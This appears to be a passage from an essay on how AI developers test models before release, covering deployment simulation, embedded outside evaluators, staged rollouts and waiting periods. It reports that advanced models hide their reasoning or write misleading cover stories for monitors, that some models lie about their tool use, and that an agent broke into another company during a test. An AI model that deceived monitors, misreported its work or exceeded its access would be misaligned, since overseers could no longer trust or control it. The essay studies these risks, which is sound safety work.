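- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while it was under way.
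- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable by monitors. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

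According to reports later in the month, OpenAI dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the outside safety group Redwood Research. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. On 29 October, twenty US House Democrats wrote to OpenAI to ask what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal.

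Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Disappearing messages leave no record, which would make it hard for OpenAI to prove a leak and for the researchers to disprove one. The company has a legitimate reason to guard some information, since details of how an agent broke into another company could help someone repeat the attack. But it has not said publicly which rule each person broke, so other employees can't easily learn from the case what is allowed.

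That uncertainty matters to the sentinel argument whoever is right. Korbak et al. write that former colleagues have become afraid to speak, and they ask OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They are a party to the dispute, and the fear they describe is hard to measure. Koch, who helps whistleblowers at AI companies, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the dismissals show the danger of letting developers oversee themselves.

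The dispute is mainly about what staff may share with outsiders, and it is not evidence that employees have stopped reporting faults to their managers. But if outside evaluators learn less, the public has to rely more on the company's own account of what its early users found.

### What staff say about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) describes internal debates at the two companies, based on more than two dozen sources. According to the sources, many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be safely released. In internal tests, the companies have found these models difficult or even impossible to control. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want companies to stop training new models.

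Developers rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning to notice faults, but according to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the monitors. If so, a clean monitoring record would be weaker evidence than it was for earlier models.

Employees who knew what a release could involve told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. It had already delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

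The article does not show how common these doubts are. Its two dozen sources are anonymous, were willing to talk to a reporter, and make up a small fraction of the staff at two large companies. Some may also have wanted to influence a decision that was still under debate.

Their warnings are still more informative than silence from the same number of employees. People with shares in a company and a duty of confidentiality have reasons to keep quiet, so they are less likely to speak to a reporter over something trivial. Silence is harder to interpret because colleagues who work under the same rules, and have watched the same people lose their jobs, don't decide independently whether to speak. If ten employees knew of a serious problem and each had an independent 20% chance of speaking up, there would be an 89% chance of hearing from at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). In the worst case, where they all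 speak or all stay silent together, that chance falls to 20%.

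## Correcting for an unrepresentative first group

A developer can't make a few thousand employees and invited testers resemble a billion users, but it already has a record of what those users ask. OpenAI has begun to use that record in place of early users, through a method called deployment simulation. The new model writes the next reply in real conversations that people had with an older model. ChatGPT's past users resemble its future users much more than OpenAI's staff do, and the method doesn't require those past users to use the new model.

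### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers who measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2, describe five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
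3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each known kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to the new model's real conversations and compare the results.

The last step makes the method easier to check than most safety tests, because a forecast of 16 incidents per 100,000 replies can turn out to be wrong after release. Nothing that happens after release can disprove a 95% pass rate on a set of difficult prompts, since that score doesn't predict anything in particular.

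The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Using GPT-5 as the grader, they tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content, invented facts and replies that reinforce delusions. Most of the forecasts were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release, then improved the method and registered new ones after it, but before looking at the real rates.

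### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know if a problem is about to become more common. OpenAI already tested for this with prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, while the prompts did so in seven, about as many as guessing would. In three of the other six cases, the prompts gave no prediction because neither model produced any extremist content in the test.

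The difficult prompts also came from real users, but they are a poor basis for forecasts because someone selected them for their difficulty. For the same reason, red-team results are weak evidence of how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

The simulation was less reliable at predicting exact rates. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 7 or 15. Some errors were far larger, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

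| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 2 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

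The error for emotional reliance is smaller but more troubling, because this is one of the harms that staff and red teams are least likely to encounter. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall slightly, to about 106,000 replies per billion that encouraged an unhealthy dependence on the model. Instead, it more than doubled, to about 321,000 per billion. The score of 12 out of 13 doesn't reflect this error because it covers only disallowed content.

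On average, the simulation also did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, although it came closer in 11 of the 20 categories. The researchers point out that many rates had hardly changed, which favours a forecast of no change. Rates changed substantially in 11 categories, and the simulation came closer in eight of those. However, a developer can't decide in advance to trust the simulation only for those categories, because it doesn't learn which rates have changed until after the release. For now, the method seems more useful for warning of large changes than for measuring risk.

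To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the conversations and the model were the same, any gap between the replayed and real rates had to come from the simulated conditions. These conditions caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had matched real conditions perfectly, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Past users therefore represented later users fairly well, as the first premise of the sentinel argument requires. The second premise held less well, because the conditions in the simulation differed somewhat from those the new model would work under after release. OpenAI has since fixed one suspected cause, a difference between the software that ran the simulation and the software that runs ChatGPT.

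Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find problems nobody expected. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated search of simulated replies would have found it before that model's release. But this is only one example, identified in hindsight, and the fault was fairly common.

### The price of an older sample

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so the researchers tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to have their anonymised chats published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three newer models.

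Forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 when based on WildChat, compared with 1.75 when based on recent ChatGPT conversations. If the true rate is 20 per 100,000, a typical forecast from recent conversations would be about 11 or 35, and one from WildChat would be about 8 or 49. The difference is a rare measurement of how much an unrepresentative sample increases forecast error. The comparison can't separate the effect of WildChat's users being volunteers from the effect of their talking to much weaker models two or three years earlier.

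Forecasts from WildChat were still right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. But WildChat's users were members of the public who brought their own questions. Forecasts from the conversations of staff and red teams would probably be worse, because so many of those conversations involve programming or deliberate attacks.

### Simulating an agent's surroundings

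Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on what their tools return. A developer that lets an unreleased agent use live systems to test whether it would damage them risks causing that damage.

OpenAI's solution was to have another language model simulate the tools. The researchers had GPT-5.5 continue about 120,000 sessions in which employees had used a coding agent running GPT-5.4. The model simulating the tools had a copy of the code from the time of the session, the original record, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. A language model judge then saw one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. Without these aids, the judge mistakenly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

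OpenAI found GPT-5.5 more misaligned than its predecessor in most categories before staff generally had used it. The method therefore helps with the fourth premise, that harm stays within the first group, because an agent in the simulation can delete only copies of files. Employees' sessions are also the right sample for deciding whether to open a model to staff, but they are a poor sample for predicting what the agent will do for a shop owner with no coding experience.

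### What old conversations can't show

The ChatGPT study left out people who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for improving its models. It also left out business accounts, outside developers, conversations with attached files and Temporary Chats, a more private mode of ChatGPT. Reweighting can't restore groups that are missing altogether, and these gaps may matter for safety. Someone with a frightening or shameful problem has good reason to choose a Temporary Chat, and a patient who wants a test result explained may upload it as a file.

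The method can also miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure at that rate would occur 5,000 times in a billion messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample conversations where trouble is likely, then correct for this. In their study of Claude, Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. At that rate, a developer would need to replay 30 million randomly chosen conversations to test a model on 100,000 of these, but only the 100,000 if it picked them out first.

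The new model also writes only one reply, in a conversation that an older model has shaped. The simulation can show whether the new model would agree with a delusion a user already holds, but not whether it would lead someone into one over three weeks. In early experiments, simulating several replies didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but those experiments forecast how often single replies break a rule, so they wouldn't show a gradual change in the user.

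People also rarely ask a model to do things they know it can't do. If a new agent can run an online shop unattended for a week, conversations with its predecessor will contain few requests like that. The models in the study were fairly similar, and the researchers warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden jump in capability.

### Recruiting the people most at risk

Closing some of these gaps requires live users, so a developer could recruit people who differ from its staff in the traits that matter. People without expert knowledge are the easiest to include. In one study, members of the public did far worse with medical chatbots than the chatbots did alone. The study used written scenarios, so a bad answer put nobody's health at risk, and a developer could repeat such a study before each release. This would make the testers more like the public in what they know,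 but not in their state of mind.

Recruiting people who are prone to psychosis or suicidal thoughts is much harder to justify. The developer would be choosing people because they are likely to be hurt, even if the test harmed no more people than a larger representative one would. Someone in a manic episode may be unable to give meaningful consent, and payment could tempt participants to hide how ill they feel, as it does in drug trials.

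A developer could adapt some precautions from Phase I clinics, such as starting with one participant, keeping sessions short, having a clinician present and stopping after the first serious reaction. But each precaution makes the test less like the use that worries people, in which someone talks to a chatbot alone at night for weeks. The clinician's presence, for example, may prevent the harm the test was meant to reveal. Such a study would therefore help with the first premise, that early users are as susceptible as later ones, but weaken the second, that they are as exposed.

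The ethical case is stronger if participants already use a chatbot, because they would face extra risk only if the new model were worse than the current one. A developer could make that less likely by first replaying distressed users' past conversations through the new model, and by asking people who have recovered to try it and say which replies would once have harmed them. Neither step would reach people who don't yet know they are at risk, such as the Vanderbilt patients who were having their first psychotic episode.

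### Volunteers and random samples

The optional test phase that OpenAI planned after the GPT-4o update would mainly help with the third premise, that someone notices and reports problems. The volunteers have agreed to use an unfinished product and expect to comment on it. But people who sign up for early versions probably know more about AI and enjoy it more than most users do. A developer could reweight the volunteers by age, country or type of use, but not by a trait it hasn't measured, such as how readily they believe a chatbot.

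A gradual release to randomly chosen users has the opposite strengths. The first 1% resemble the other 99% in every trait, measured or not, and use the same product in the same way. This method therefore satisfies the first two premises better than any other. However, these users haven't volunteered and may not know that they have a new model.

Software companies have released updates this way for years and call it canarying, after the miners' canaries. Google's *Canarying Releases* explains that test environments are never identical to the real one, so some defects appear only with real traffic. Microsoft advises its customers to release an update to wider and wider groups as it proves reliable. Slack aims to detect a bad update before it reaches 10% of its systems.

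That target would be far too loose for a chatbot. A tenth of a billion users is 100 million people, and harm to a person is harder to reverse than a fault on a server. An AI developer also needs to decide in advance what would make it stop a rollout, as investigators do in drug trials. OpenAI concluded that something was wrong with its GPT-4o update two days after the update had reached everyone.

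A developer could use deployment simulation to set the stopping rule, for example by pausing the release if any kind of misbehaviour turns out to be twice as common as forecast. For emotional reliance in GPT-5.4, the forecast was about 11 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was about 32. ChatGPT users sent about 26 messages a week on average in mid-2025, so 4,000 randomly chosen users would receive about 100,000 replies in a week. That would be enough to show that the forecast was badly wrong, provided the cases were spread over many users. A rule this strict would also cause false alarms, but these would only delay the release briefly. They would happen because the simulation is sometimes wrong by more than a factor of two even when nothing is wrong with the model.

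Detecting harm to users takes far more people than detecting bad replies. Suppose a new model raised the share of users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week from 0.07% to 0.077%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, a developer would need to compare about 2.4 million people using the new model with as many using the old one. Each group would be less than 0.3% of the users on a service with a billion users, so a staged release could include enough people, but no group of staff or trusted testers would be large enough.

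Gradual release does little to support the fourth premise. An agent that can break into other companies' systems can do so for one of the first 4,000 users as easily as for any later user.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so a test of a finished model could not have caught it. The risk depends on a company's monitors and habits as well as on the model, and models can recognise tests. Apollo proposes embedding outside evaluators within the company, with the same access as employees.

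After the break-in, the heads of several AI companies said they wanted this too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026. Later that month, more than 100 researchers and other specialists signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators control what they write, disclose conflicts of interest, and have no other significant business with the companies they assess. They also asked each company to embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree.

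In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Sets its own priorities within that run |
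| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These agreements could help with the third premise, because they make outsiders partly responsible for noticing and reporting problems. Apollo Research's team will look at training and internal use as well as tests. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says that Apollo's right to explain publicly what it could not examine is an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

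The access is still much narrower than an employee's, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its terms are not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request to see more, although Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce will test at least one model that only insiders can use. The results for such models will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can't publish them.

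NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. That could discourage the staff with the most worrying things to report, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

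In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. If he is right about the contract work, the arrangement is hard to reconcile with the Forum's condition on other business.

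Even full access would not make embedded evaluators representative of the public. They are specialists, and they resemble the public no more than OpenAI's own researchers do. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that their work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Employees' warnings before the Hugging Face incident seem to have failed for that reason.

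### A waiting period before internal use

Staff often start using a model before anyone has tested it thoroughly. Apollo Research has warned that companies may discover what an internal system can do through "dogfooding", using their own product for daily work, instead of through careful assessment. Several people have therefore proposed a compulsory wait.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, sets out a detailed version. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of a model. For a fixed number of days afterwards, it could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90, because some faults of more capable models, such as those that involve long tasks or many agents, take longer to appear. It would apply only to models substantially more capable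 than the last one to complete a wait. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one version, for instance to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also supports a wait, but because he fears that companies will use each model to build the next one faster and faster. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports that he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, and that Anthropic has committed to 14. Gould and Bostock put these figures into a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only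 slightly worse.

A wait that delays superintelligence only briefly can still be useful as a safety test. It gives faults more time to appear before staff depend on the model, which helps with the third premise of the sentinel argument. It also protects the staff and anyone their agents could harm.

How much a longer review helps depends on what testers do with the time. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview missed the model's most worrying behaviour, and another 59 days of the same tests might have missed it too. Replaying employees' old coding sessions would be a better use of the time, because it imitates the work in which that behaviour appeared.

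The wait also would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. That happened during a safety test, which annawang's rule allows from the first day, and the agents had begun misbehaving in training. annawang chose not to block further training during the wait, partly because a block would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Testing and training would therefore need their own protection, such as stricter isolation from the internet.

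### The gap between internal and public models

A different proposal would have the public go first. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton argues that companies should use only publicly released models for their own AI research. In his view, keeping the best models internal makes it harder for outsiders to see how fast AI is advancing and needlessly intensifies the race between developers. He estimates that from late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models led its public ones by about five points on average on an index of AI capability.

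Brinton's rule would help with the third premise in one respect, because many more people could find a model's faults before the company used it to build the next one. But the rule could make the first release more dangerous, because a company that wanted to use a model for its research would have a strong reason to release it early. The public would also lose some of the protection it gets from closely monitored staff, who found the faults in Mythos Preview and in the model that OpenAI paused.

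The principle in his title, that a model unsafe for the public is also unsafe for AI research, holds for some dangers better than for others. An agent that ignores its instructions is at least as dangerous inside the company, where it has wider permissions. A model that would help criminals break into hospitals' computers poses much less risk when only a small group of vetted researchers can use it. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public mainly because it could help criminals break into computers, but the danger its own staff encountered was the model ignoring instructions.

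A waiting period would narrow the gap without forcing anyone to release a model. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* dates the model's announcement to 7 April. Under a 60-day wait starting on 24 February, Anthropic's researchers could not have used the model to build its successor until 25 April. By then, selected partners outside the company could have been using it for defensive work for more than two weeks.
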